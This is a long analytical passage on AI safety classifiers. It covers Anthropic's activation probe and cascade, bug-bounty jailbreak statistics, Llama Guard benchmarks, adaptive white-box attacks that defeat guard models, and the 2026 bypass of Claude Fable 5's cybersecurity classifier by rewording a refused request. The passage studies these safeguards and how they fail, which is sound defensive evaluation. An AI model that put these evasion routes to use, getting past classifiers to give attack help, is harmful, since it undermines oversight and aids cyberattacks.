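The production system screens traffic with a linear probe instead of a small language model. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

zₖ = u·aₖ + b

Here aₖ holds the activations from all the guarded model's layers at token k, u holds the weights, and b is a constant. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

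One odd word can briefly raise the score, so Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on its average score over the last 16 tokens. Much shorter and longer windows did worse. In use, the probe keeps a running average, which requires storing only one number.

Training has to cope with the fact that each label describes a complete exchange. A harmful answer often opens harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving those opening words a low score. The researchers therefore weight the loss at each token by

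wₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where sₖ is the averaged score at token k. The total loss is the sum of wₖ·L(y, pₖ), where pₖ is sₖ converted to a probability and L is the same binary cross-entropy that Anthropic used for its first classifiers. Take three tokens with averaged scores of −3, −3 and 3. The third gets 99.5% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the low scores on the opening tokens cost almost nothing. If it is harmless, the false alarm on the third token makes up nearly the whole loss, which suits a system where a single flag ends the answer. In the researchers' tests, this worked better than the running maximum that Sharma and colleagues had used in 2025.

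Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with the cascade's two classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work had not been used in training. With each classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. The probe did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the larger one, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

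Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's score worked better than using either alone. It also beat averaging the scores of the two language-model classifiers, which takes more compute. This is probably because the two classifiers ranked the attacks more similarly than the probe and the larger classifier did, so an attack that fooled the larger classifier was less likely to fool the probe as well. The researchers chose the weights using the same attacks they tested on, but this can have inflated the result only slightly, because equal weights did nearly as well. A larger concern is that the test used a fixed set of attacks, which the red-teamers had probably written against systems without a probe.

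For escalated exchanges, the production system computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

An exchange that scores 4 on the probe and −2 on the classifier gets a final score of 1.3, so an attacker who evades only the classifier may still fail. If the attacker keeps the probe's score below the escalation threshold, the exchange never reaches the classifier. The system therefore depends heavily on how hard the probe is to evade. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its final output.

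Evidence from Google DeepMind gives some reason for doubt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In a cascade, the probe decides the cases where its score is clearly high or low and passes the rest, about 8%, to the language model. The cascade made fewer errors than either did alone, although the error bars were wide.

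But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until Kramár and colleagues changed how the probes combine information across tokens. None of their improvements significantly reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks. They studied only requests, in a field where harmful and legitimate questions look much alike, so their result does not carry over directly to Anthropic's system. It does show that a probe can use little compute and be accurate on ordinary test data without being much harder for a determined attacker to beat.

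### The four systems

Cunningham and colleagues report three measurements for each system:

| System | Computing used by the classifiers, relative to the previous generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found per 1,000 red-team queries | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
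| Production system | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets passing answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Answers pass under the same half-score criterion as in the 2025 bug bounty. The researchers divided the number of such attacks by the number of queries because some systems faced far more red-teaming than others.

### Why 4.4% and 0.005 do not belong in one row

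The 4.4% from 2025 is a success rate on fixed prompts, while the new figure of 0.005 is the number of vulnerabilities human red-teamers found per thousand queries. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor, lists 86%, 4.4% and "0.005 per 1,000 queries" in one table row labelled jailbreak success rate. Since 4.4% is 44 per thousand, the row implies an 8,800-fold improvement.

In the 2025 test, one harmful answer to one prompt counted as a success. A high-risk vulnerability has to work on at least six questions, and it counts once however many harmful answers it produces. Anthropic's 2025 prompts were finished attacks that had already worked on a model without safeguards, while the red-teamers' queries include early drafts and failed attempts.

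The change of unit accounts for most of the apparent 8,700-fold improvement. The previous generation had a success rate of 44 per thousand on fixed prompts and a discovery rate of 0.01871 per thousand, about 2,350 times lower. The two tests used different versions of that generation, but better classifiers can't plausibly explain the gap. Without it, the improvement is 3.7-fold, from a discovery rate of 0.01871 per thousand to 0.00505.

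Cunningham and colleagues do not say how many individual harmful answers the red-teamers obtained, so readers cannot calculate a violation rate for the production system. The closest equivalent to the 4.4% is the probe's 1.4% on fixed red-team exchanges, but the two figures come from different prompts, forbidden subjects and guarded models.

There were good reasons to move away from fixed prompts. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a developer who relies only on synthetic tests can overfit the classifier to a limited set of cases. They also found that faults in the software around a classifier can be effective jailbreaks, and people attacking the complete system may find them.

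The new measure also has a weakness, because it counts every query as equal effort. If one participant had scripted 50,000 trivial variations of a failed attack, the production system's discovery rate would have fallen by a fifth with no change to the classifier. The red-teamers sent an average of 114 queries per estimated hour, or one every 32 seconds, which suggests that many of the queries were automated or lightly edited.

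The researchers counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. This seems sensible, but it makes the denominator depend on the classifier being tested. It would also exclude queries from a careful attacker who rarely triggered a refusal.

### One discovery in 198,000 queries

The discovery rates look precise, but they come from very few discoveries:

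| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Rate per 1,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

The intervals here treat discoveries as independent rare events, which follow a Poisson distribution. For a single discovery, the upper limit is the average number λ at which seeing one or none would have only a 2.5% chance:

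e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025

The solution is λ ≈ 5.6. Over 198 thousand queries, that is 0.028 per thousand, well above the previous generation's measured rate of 0.0187. If several of the discoveries were variations on one idea, the true uncertainty is even greater.

The production system's vulnerability discovery rate, based on one discovery in 198,000 queries, is 73% lower than the previous generation's. If the two systems were equally weak, that many queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Allowing for uncertainty in the older rate too, the true change could be anything from a 99% reduction to an 80% increase. The red-teamers would have had to send about 300,000 queries and still find only one vulnerability for the upper limit on the production system's rate to fall below the previous generation's measured rate.

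There is even less evidence that the production system is harder to beat than the cascade before it. If the production system had the same underlying vulnerability rate as the cascade, the red-teamers would still have had about an even chance of finding at most one vulnerability. A second discovery would have raised the production system's measured rate to 0.0101, higher than the rates for both the cascade and the exchange classifier.

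The counts better support the broader claim that judging whole exchanges helps. All three newer systems do this, and together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation, a 57% lower rate. This evidence is moderate: if the redesign had made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the newer systems would occur about 4.5% of the time. The case that adding a probe makes the system more robust still rests on the static tests.

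These calculations also assume that the attackers were equally capable and their tasks equally hard, but Anthropic changed the task partway through. Before testing the cascade, it replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their marking criteria, for practice. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and shifted money from narrow jailbreaks to ones that answered many questions. Most of these changes should have made attackers more effective, so the rates may understate how much the newer systems improved. But the replacement questions may have been harder, and the systems did not all protect the same model.

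The fairest comparisons are between systems tested under the same rules. The previous generation had 13 vulnerabilities to the exchange classifier's 2, and the cascade had 5 to the production system's 1. Chance could explain either difference. The counts also leave out what people found outside the bounty programme, including the experts' universal jailbreaks of an early version.

### Eight questions and 1,736 hours

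Anthropic says that no red-teamer has found a universal jailbreak in the production system, but this claim depends partly on the paper's definition, which requires passing answers to all eight questions. The one high-risk vulnerability must therefore have yielded passing answers to six or seven. Sharma and colleagues had defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a field, and an attack that got passing answers to seven of the eight would arguably qualify.

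A jailbreak that gets past the classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. Some jailbreaks of the previous generation of classifiers cut Claude's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. The drop varied between jailbreaks, and Anthropic expects that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

The red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system, estimated from usage logs, as in 2025. They made one discovery in that time, so the rate per hour is as uncertain as the rate of one per 198,000 queries. The true average could be as little as 310 hours per discovery.

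The person who found the vulnerability needed 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues note that the quickest discovery in each of the other systems took less time, but this comparison favours the system with the fewest discoveries. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours, the fastest of 13 would take about 2.3 hours on average. An automated attacker might also be faster than a person. Anthropic's Anvil system later found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 biosecurity tests, according to a Chinese press report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

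### Baselines for cost and refusals

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in computing in their abstract. This compares the production system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of the four systems. Its relative computing use is 150%, about 43 times the production system's 3.5%. The reduction is about 29-fold against the previous generation and 8-fold against the two-stage cascade. The paper also reports a 100-fold reduction for a cascade with a probe, compared with running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on every exchange in a test set. In production, the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, so the same comparison would give a reduction of about 18-fold if the escalated exchanges were of average length.

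All these ratios compare the cost of one set of classifiers with another, but users and operators also pay for the model being guarded. Anthropic estimates that the production system would add about 1% to the computing cost of Claude Opus 4. The 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 was for a cheaper model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model, so part of the fall from 23.7% to 1% comes from the choice of model. Still, a 29-fold saving is too large for any reasonable choice of baseline to eliminate.

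The choice of baseline matters more for refusals. Anthropic's 87% drop is from the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025 to the production system's 0.050%. Compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the previous generation, the drop is just under a third, or 23 fewer refusals per 100,000 queries.

The 0.38 points were an increase in refusals over the unguarded model, counted per conversation, while the newer figures are the share of all production queries that the classifiers refused. Because one conversation can contain many queries, counting by query is enough to make the newer figures smaller. If the conversations in the 2025 sample averaged five queries and each blocked one contained a single refusal, 0.38% of conversations would be about 0.08% of queries, close to the 0.073%. NeuralTrust's table lists 0.38% and 0.05% side by side as increases in false refusals.

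Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, so it may include some correct refusals. The figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real traffic without blocking anything. The figures for the other systems come from the first week after release. The paper does not report the number of queries, but about 90,000 per system would be enough to distinguish 0.073% from 0.050%, and Anthropic's weekly traffic is surely far larger.

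The exchange classifier refused about half as many queries as the previous generation, so a stricter threshold does not explain why red-teamers found vulnerabilities in it less often. The production system, however, refused 39% more queries than the cascade, so some of its apparent advantage in robustness could come from blocking more.

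## Llama Guard and other open-weight guard models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight guard model, because its developer has published the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Independent researchers can test it without the developer's help, and attackers can study it just as closely. In contrast, outsiders can attack Anthropic's classifiers only by sending queries to Claude.

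Meta's Llama Guard was one of the first open-weight guard models. Meta released four main versions between December 2023 and April 2025, and its *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes version 4 as the latest. Meta found version 4 better than version 3 at most tasks, but the scores published at each release make it look much worse than its predecessors because Meta had changed the test.

### Four versions and four test sets

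Llama Guard is a language model that reads a conversation and a list of forbidden categories, then answers "safe" or "unsafe" and names any categories the conversation violates. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) built version 1 from Llama 2 7B, a small language model. Meta's red-teamers labelled 13,997 examples, and the researchers trained on three-quarters of them and tested on the rest. Llama Guard therefore had an advantage over its competitors, because the test followed the same policy as its training data.

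Meta describes each version in a model card, a short technical document that accompanies a model. The later cards mostly report F1, which combines two rates. Precision, P, is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, and recall, R, is another name for the detection rate:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

The model card for the first version of Llama Guard does not name its metric. According to a user's thread on Hugging Face, the website that hosts the model, the metric is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. AUPRC covers every classification threshold, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

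The scores below measure how well each classifier classified answers in Meta's internal tests. The last column gives the same classifier's score on the test Meta used for the next version.

| Version | Policy | Input | Score at release | Score on the next version's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, December 2023 | 6 categories | Text | AUPRC 0.953 | AUPRC 0.854 |
| 2, April 2024 | 11 categories | Text | F1 0.915, false positives 4.0% | F1 0.877, false positives 8.1% |
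| 3, July 2024 | 14 categories | Text in eight languages, tool use | F1 0.939, false positives 4.0% | F1 0.53, false positives 14% |
| 4, April 2025 | 14 categories | Text and images | F1 0.61, false positives 11% | No later version |

Meta compared the first version of Llama Guard with commercial moderation services. On Meta's own test of prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's service scored 0.764. On OpenAI's test, OpenAI's service scored slightly higher, 0.856 to 0.847. Inan and colleagues warn that such comparisons are difficult because each classifier and each test set follows its own policy.

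For Llama Guard 2, Meta widened the policy from six categories of harm to eleven. In Meta's comparison, the new version had an F1 of 0.915 and the first version had 0.665. Meta attributes the first version's lower score to the added categories, which it was not trained to detect. Some of the gap therefore reflects the wider policy, and Meta gives no separate comparison on the original six categories.

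Another of Meta's experiments shows how much a guard model's score depends on whether its policy matches the test's. Version 2 had an F1 of 0.736 on BeaverTails, a public test with a broader definition of harm. A copy that Meta trained on BeaverTails examples had an F1 of 0.852, but its false-positive rate on that test was 10.1%, up from 5.9%.

Version 3 added defamation, elections and the abuse of code-running tools to the policy. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, version 3 wrongly flagged 4.0% of harmless answers in English, while version 2 flagged 8.1% on the same test. Version 2's own card reports a rate of 4.0% on a different test, so comparing the rates on the two cards would hide the improvement. Among other languages, the false positive rate fell from 7.8% to 3.0% in Thai but rose in French, Portuguese and Spanish.

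The scores change most with version 4. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* gives it a recall of 69% in English, 4 points higher than version 3. That puts version 3 at about 65% on this test, compared with 93% on its own test. The drop may be partly because Meta this time weighted every category equally, so a rare, difficult category counted as much as a common, easy one.

The mix of harmful and harmless examples also seems to have changed. If π is the share of test items that are harmful and F is the false-positive rate, then

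P = πR/(πR + (1 − π)F)

Solving for π with the published scores suggests that about 43% of the items in version 3's test were harmful, compared with 16% in version 4's. The 16% is a rough estimate because Meta averaged version 4's scores over categories. If 43% of the items in version 4's test had been harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would have given an F1 of about 0.75 instead of 0.61.

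A new version's improvement can be measured only by running it and the earlier version on the same test. In English, Llama Guard 4 raised recall from 65% to 69% and flagged fewer harmless answers than Llama Guard 3. In seven other languages, its recall was 43%, two points below Llama Guard 3's. On prompts with several images, its recall was 20 points above that of Meta's earlier Llama Guard 3 11B Vision. But the earlier model accepts only one image, so Meta gave it only the last image in each prompt.

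None of these scores is a violation rate, but *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) comes closer by measuring how much Llama Guard 3 reduces violations. Screening both requests for help with cyberattacks and the answers to them reduced violations by 50.4% for the largest Llama 3 model and by 53.9% for a smaller one. About half the harmful answers still got through, although the requests were plainly malicious. Llama Guard 3 also blocked 10% of borderline harmless requests when it screened both requests and answers, compared with 2% when it screened only answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also reports Llama Guard 3's effect as a relative reduction from the unguarded model's violation rate, alongside the increase in false refusals.

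### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

In November 2025, Young published an evaluation of ten guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 attack categories. The models came from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Allen AI, and included two sizes of Llama Guard 3 but not Llama Guard 4. Accuracy is the share of prompts a model classified correctly, by flagging harmful ones or allowing harmless ones.

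| Guard model | Overall accuracy (95% interval) | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3% (83.4–87.1) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8% (80.8–84.8) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 78.0% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.0% (78.9–83.0) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 77.1% | 88.0% |
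| ShieldGemma-2B | 62.4% (59.9–64.8) | 66.2% | 27.6% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.7% (58.2–63.3) | 64.8% | 24.1% | 44.8% | 89.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9% (57.4–62.5) | 60.9% | 51.0% | 57.6% | 64.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 55.5% (52.9–58.0) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49.9% | 65.7% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 54.7% (52.2–57.2) | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32.2% | 95.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% (45.9–51.0) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 97.3% |
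| LlamaGuard-7B | 38.0% (35.5–40.5) | Not given | Not given | 4.5% | 99.4% |

Young calls LlamaGuard-7B a community fine-tune, but judging by its model card, it is a copy of Meta's version 1.

Every model in the table with a score for both groups did worse on the new prompts. But the two groups contain very different proportions of harmful prompts. Young's totals imply that the public group has 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new group has 135 harmful and 10 harmless. A program that allowed every prompt would score 38.5% on the public group and 6.9% on the new one, a gap of about 32 points.

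A fairer comparison is the share of harmful prompts each model caught in each group, which can be estimated from the published totals. Llama Guard 3 8B caught about 22% of the public harmful prompts and between 19% and 27% of the new ones, so its 26-point gap in accuracy is almost entirely due to the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90% of the public harmful prompts but only 29% to 36% of the new ones, a real gap that is far larger than the 8-point margin of error on the new prompts.

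Young suggests that smaller guard models may generalise better, partly because Llama Guard 3 1B was more accurate than the 8B model. The 1B model caught more harmful prompts but correctly allowed only 64.1% of harmless ones, compared with 97.3% for the 8B model. Averaging each model's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts gives 61% for the 1B model and 60% for the 8B model. The 1B model may simply have been set to flag more prompts, and Young did not compare the models at the same false-positive rate.

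The low detection rates for Llama Guard may also reflect a mismatch in policy. Llama Guard is designed to detect particular kinds of harmful content, and Meta offers a separate model, Llama Prompt Guard 2, for detecting attack prompts. Some of Young's labels are also debatable. Young's examples of missed attacks include a new prompt asking which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question many operators would want a chatbot to answer.

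Two of the models sometimes failed in a different way, by writing a long answer to the prompt instead of a verdict. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Some of these answers contained harmful content. In a real product, the effect would depend on whether the software treats a missing verdict as a block and whether the user could see the guard model's text.

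### Training-data contamination

Contamination happens when a model's training data includes test prompts or close copies of them. The model may then recognise those prompts, and its score will overstate how well it judges unfamiliar ones. This can happen by accident. Meta found that its training data for Llama Guard 2 overlapped with the BeaverTails test, probably because both drew on the same collection of prompts from Anthropic. Meta divided the data again to remove the overlap before reporting a score.

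Young tested for contamination by comparing accuracy on the public prompts with accuracy on the new ones, which no developer could have trained on, but did not search any model's training data. Young acknowledges that the gap in accuracy can't prove contamination, because the new prompts also differ in style.

A simple calculation shows how much contamination it would take to explain Qwen3Guard-8B's result. Suppose a share c of the public harmful prompts was in its training data and it caught all of those. If it caught the rest at the rate a that it managed on new prompts, its detection rate on the public prompts would be

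c + (1 − c)a

When a is about 33%, c would have to be about 85% to produce the observed 90%. That is possible, since these collections are small and easy to download, but contamination would have to be nearly complete.

Young's results by category suggest that difficulty matters too. The models' average error rate was 56.9% on jailbreaks collected from the internet in 2022 and 2023. It ranged from 8.9% to 27.8% across the categories of JailbreakBench, a collection of plainer requests. Both collections were public, so publication alone did not make prompts easy to catch. A better test for contamination would use new prompts written in the same style as the public ones, with the same proportion of harmful requests.

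### Unfamiliar attacks

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these problems by testing LlamaGuard-8B on the same requests with and without jailbreaks. They took 100 plainly harmful requests from a public dataset and rewrote each one using three types of jailbreak that they believed the classifier was not trained on. It blocked 72% of the plain requests, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the rewritten ones, depending on the type of jailbreak. Because the requests were otherwise identical, the drop must come from the rewriting.

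The classifier was probably Llama Guard 3 8B, which the researchers name in their later experiments. Meta had reported that version 3 caught 94% of harmful English prompts, so 72% was already poor by that standard. These figures are all detection rates, not violation rates.

Yang and colleagues then retrained guard models on examples of ten attack types, one example at a time. Llama Guard needed a median of four examples to reach its best detection rate, and AdaptiveGuard, the classifier they propose, needed two. As in Anthropic's retraining experiments, nobody adapted the attacks to the retrained models.

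### Attacks aimed at the classifier

*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) compared guard models under two versions of an automated attack. The standard version tried to get a harmful answer from the protected language model and ignored the guard model. The adaptive version also tried to get past the guard model, with white-box access to both models. For each of 50 harmful prompts, the attack had 200 rounds to improve and could try 128 candidates in each.

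All the prompts were harmful, so accuracy here is the same as the detection rate.

| Classifier | Accuracy under the standard attack | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| LADE, the researchers' own method | 1.000 | 0.480 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.997 | 0.220 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.020 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.917 | 0.000 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.613 | 0.000 |

The scores in the first column can't be results on 50 prompts, although Lee and colleagues describe both columns that way. Catching 45 of 50 would give 0.900 and catching 46 would give 0.920, but the column includes 0.917. That score matches 275 of 300, and the column's other scores also fit a total of 300. Lee and colleagues used the standard attack to make 50 prompts for each of six language models, so the first column probably covers all six models and the second only one.

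The different prompts make the exact size of each drop unreliable, but they can't plausibly explain Llama Guard 4's fall to zero. If a classifier catches none of 50 prompts, the 3/n rule puts its true detection rate below about 6%. The starting figure of 0.917 was also Llama Guard 4's best result across five ready-made attacks. It caught 29.7% on the attack it handled worst, even though that attack was not aimed at the classifier.

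LADE examines the probabilities that the protected model assigns to the first token of its answer, rather than using a separate guard model. Lee and colleagues argue that this makes LADE harder to evade, because an attacker has to change those probabilities and still get a harmful answer from the same model. Anthropic makes a similar argument for its probes. Under the adaptive attack, LADE caught 24 of the 50 prompts and WildGuard caught 11.

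That lead may not hold under other attacks. When Lee and colleagues ran a stronger adaptive attack, LADE's accuracy fell to 0.240, about the same as WildGuard's under the weaker one. They report results for the stronger attack only on LADE. They also chose the attack and its budget while proposing a competitor to the guard models, and they caution that testing against a single white-box attack does not establish robustness to others.

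They used the stronger attack to test a patch that gave LADE examples of prompts that had evaded it. On similar prompts left out of the patch, detection rose from 42.0% to 93.5%, while the false-positive rate rose from 2.2% to 5.4%. When the attack program could adapt to the patched version, LADE caught only 48% of the prompts, compared with 24% for the unpatched version. The patch still helped, but the test on fixed prompts had overstated its benefit.

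These results fit the pattern that Nasr and colleagues found in October 2025, when adaptive attacks beat most of the published defences they tested.

### Full access as a worst case

Lee and colleagues measured only whether the classifiers flagged the prompts, so Llama Guard 4's miss rate of 100% is not a violation rate. They also optimised the adaptive prompts against one small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the result does not show whether the same prompts would work on a product built around another model.

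Developers can argue that white-box tests set a worst case that attackers on a closed service may never reach. That argument is weaker for a company that uses Llama Guard 4 unchanged, because the classifier is public. The cost of computing also offers little protection by itself. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as computationally secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day.

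The reply is stronger when both the classifier and the language model are secret, because an attacker then has to develop the attack through the service itself. Even the budget Lee and colleagues allowed was 25,600 candidates for each harmful request. A company that closes accounts after repeated flags could cut off most attackers long before they sent that many.

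## Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier, June and July 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers meant to keep people from using it for cyberattacks. A few selected organisations got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Within three days, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

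On June 12 the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off everyone. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says this classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report "in over 99% of cases".

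### What "over 99%" measures

The 99% figure covers attempts to use one known technique, which Anthropic trained the new classifier to block. It doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks altered versions of that technique or other techniques, and it can't be used to estimate either. In the retraining experiments by Peng and colleagues, altered versions of known jailbreaks kept 16 times as much of their original success rate as unaltered ones did, even though nobody was searching for a way around the retrained classifier.

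Anthropic does not give the number of trials either. It would need about 300 trials with no misses, or about 475 with one, to be reasonably sure that the true block rate was above 99%.

The company also hasn't published the old classifier's block rate on the same technique, so outsiders can't calculate the improvement. If the old classifier blocked none of the attempts, the new one cut successful attempts by more than 99%. But if the old one already blocked 97%, successes fell from 3% to less than 1% of attempts, which could be a reduction of only about two-thirds.

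When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model that may still answer it. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code, so some users may get much the same result from it. The 99% therefore measures only how often the classifier stops Fable 5 from doing the task.

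Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". Their agreement carries some weight because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the export controls. But the praise covers both the safeguards that Amazon had got past and their replacement, so it doesn't show how much the safeguards improved.

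Some later accounts made the endorsement sound more specific than it was. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, presented it as applying to the new safeguards alone. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* went further and said CAISI had verified the 99% figure, though Anthropic had not claimed that CAISI did so.

The nonprofit FAR.AI later tested Fable 5 and reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the model's safeguards held. The test estimated how much a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker, so it does not provide the missing block rates for Amazon's technique.

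### The safety margin

Many cybersecurity tasks are useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic divides them into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, penetration testing, finding vulnerabilities that other available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
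| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow |

The safety margin is the set of requests that Anthropic blocks even though they are probably harmless. It includes much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, accepting more false positives so that fewer harmful requests would get through.

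A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. In a simplified example, suppose a classifier scores harmful requests 8, ambiguous ones 5 and probably harmless ones 3, and a jailbreak lowers every score by 4. Harmful requests now score 4, so they get past a threshold of 4.5. A threshold of 2 still blocks them, and the jailbreak gets only the ambiguous and probably harmless requests through. However, the lower threshold also blocks probably harmless requests made without a jailbreak.

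Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only the margin. More serious jailbreaks unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and the most serious are universal. Anthropic considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 to be minor.

This distinction complicates any count of violations. Testers who count every answer the classifier should have blocked have more ways to record a success when the margin is wider, even if the model is no more dangerous. Counting only harmful answers requires someone to decide where the margin ends.

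### Better discrimination or stricter blocking

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often. Some of the gain may therefore come from stricter blocking, which an operator can achieve by lowering a threshold. The rest would come from the classifier having learned to tell Amazon's technique from ordinary coding.

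Anthropic could separate the effect of stricter blocking from that of better discrimination by running both classifiers on the same attempts at the technique and the same harmless coding requests. Suppose the old classifier blocks 40% of the attempts and wrongly flags 2% of the coding requests, while the new one blocks 99% and flags 4%. Anthropic would then lower the old classifier's threshold until it also flags 4% of the coding requests. If the old classifier now blocks 95% of the attempts, stricter blocking explains 55 of the 59 percentage points gained. If it blocks only 50%, stricter blocking explains 10 points and better discrimination explains the other 49.

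Defensive requests may be hard to distinguish from harmful ones here. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the technique worked because it consisted of defensive requests, and predicted that any fix would make the model worse at defence. After the redeployment, she argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the model had become worse at defence. Her main evidence was Anthropic's admission about coding and debugging, so she could not say how large the loss was.

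In June, outsiders measured some of the safeguards' effects on harmless work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that before the shutdown, the share of test questions Fable 5 handed to Opus 4.8 varied between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* uses harmless academic questions, with Opus 4.8 as a control, and cautions that Anthropic could retune the classifier at any time without changing the model.

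Repeating these tests with the July classifier would give a before-and-after comparison for harmless requests. The comparison would not be useful on ProgramBench, where the rate was already at its maximum. The other test uses academic questions, which are a poor substitute for the coding requests that Anthropic says the change affected. Neither test included attempts at Amazon's technique, so they could measure the new classifier's effect on harmless requests but not how much of its gain came from better distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

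### The dispute over what counted as a violation

According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but complied with a different request. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

Anthropic argued that this gave an attacker nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the day the controls took effect, described the vulnerabilities the company had seen as minor, relatively simple and already known. Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit.

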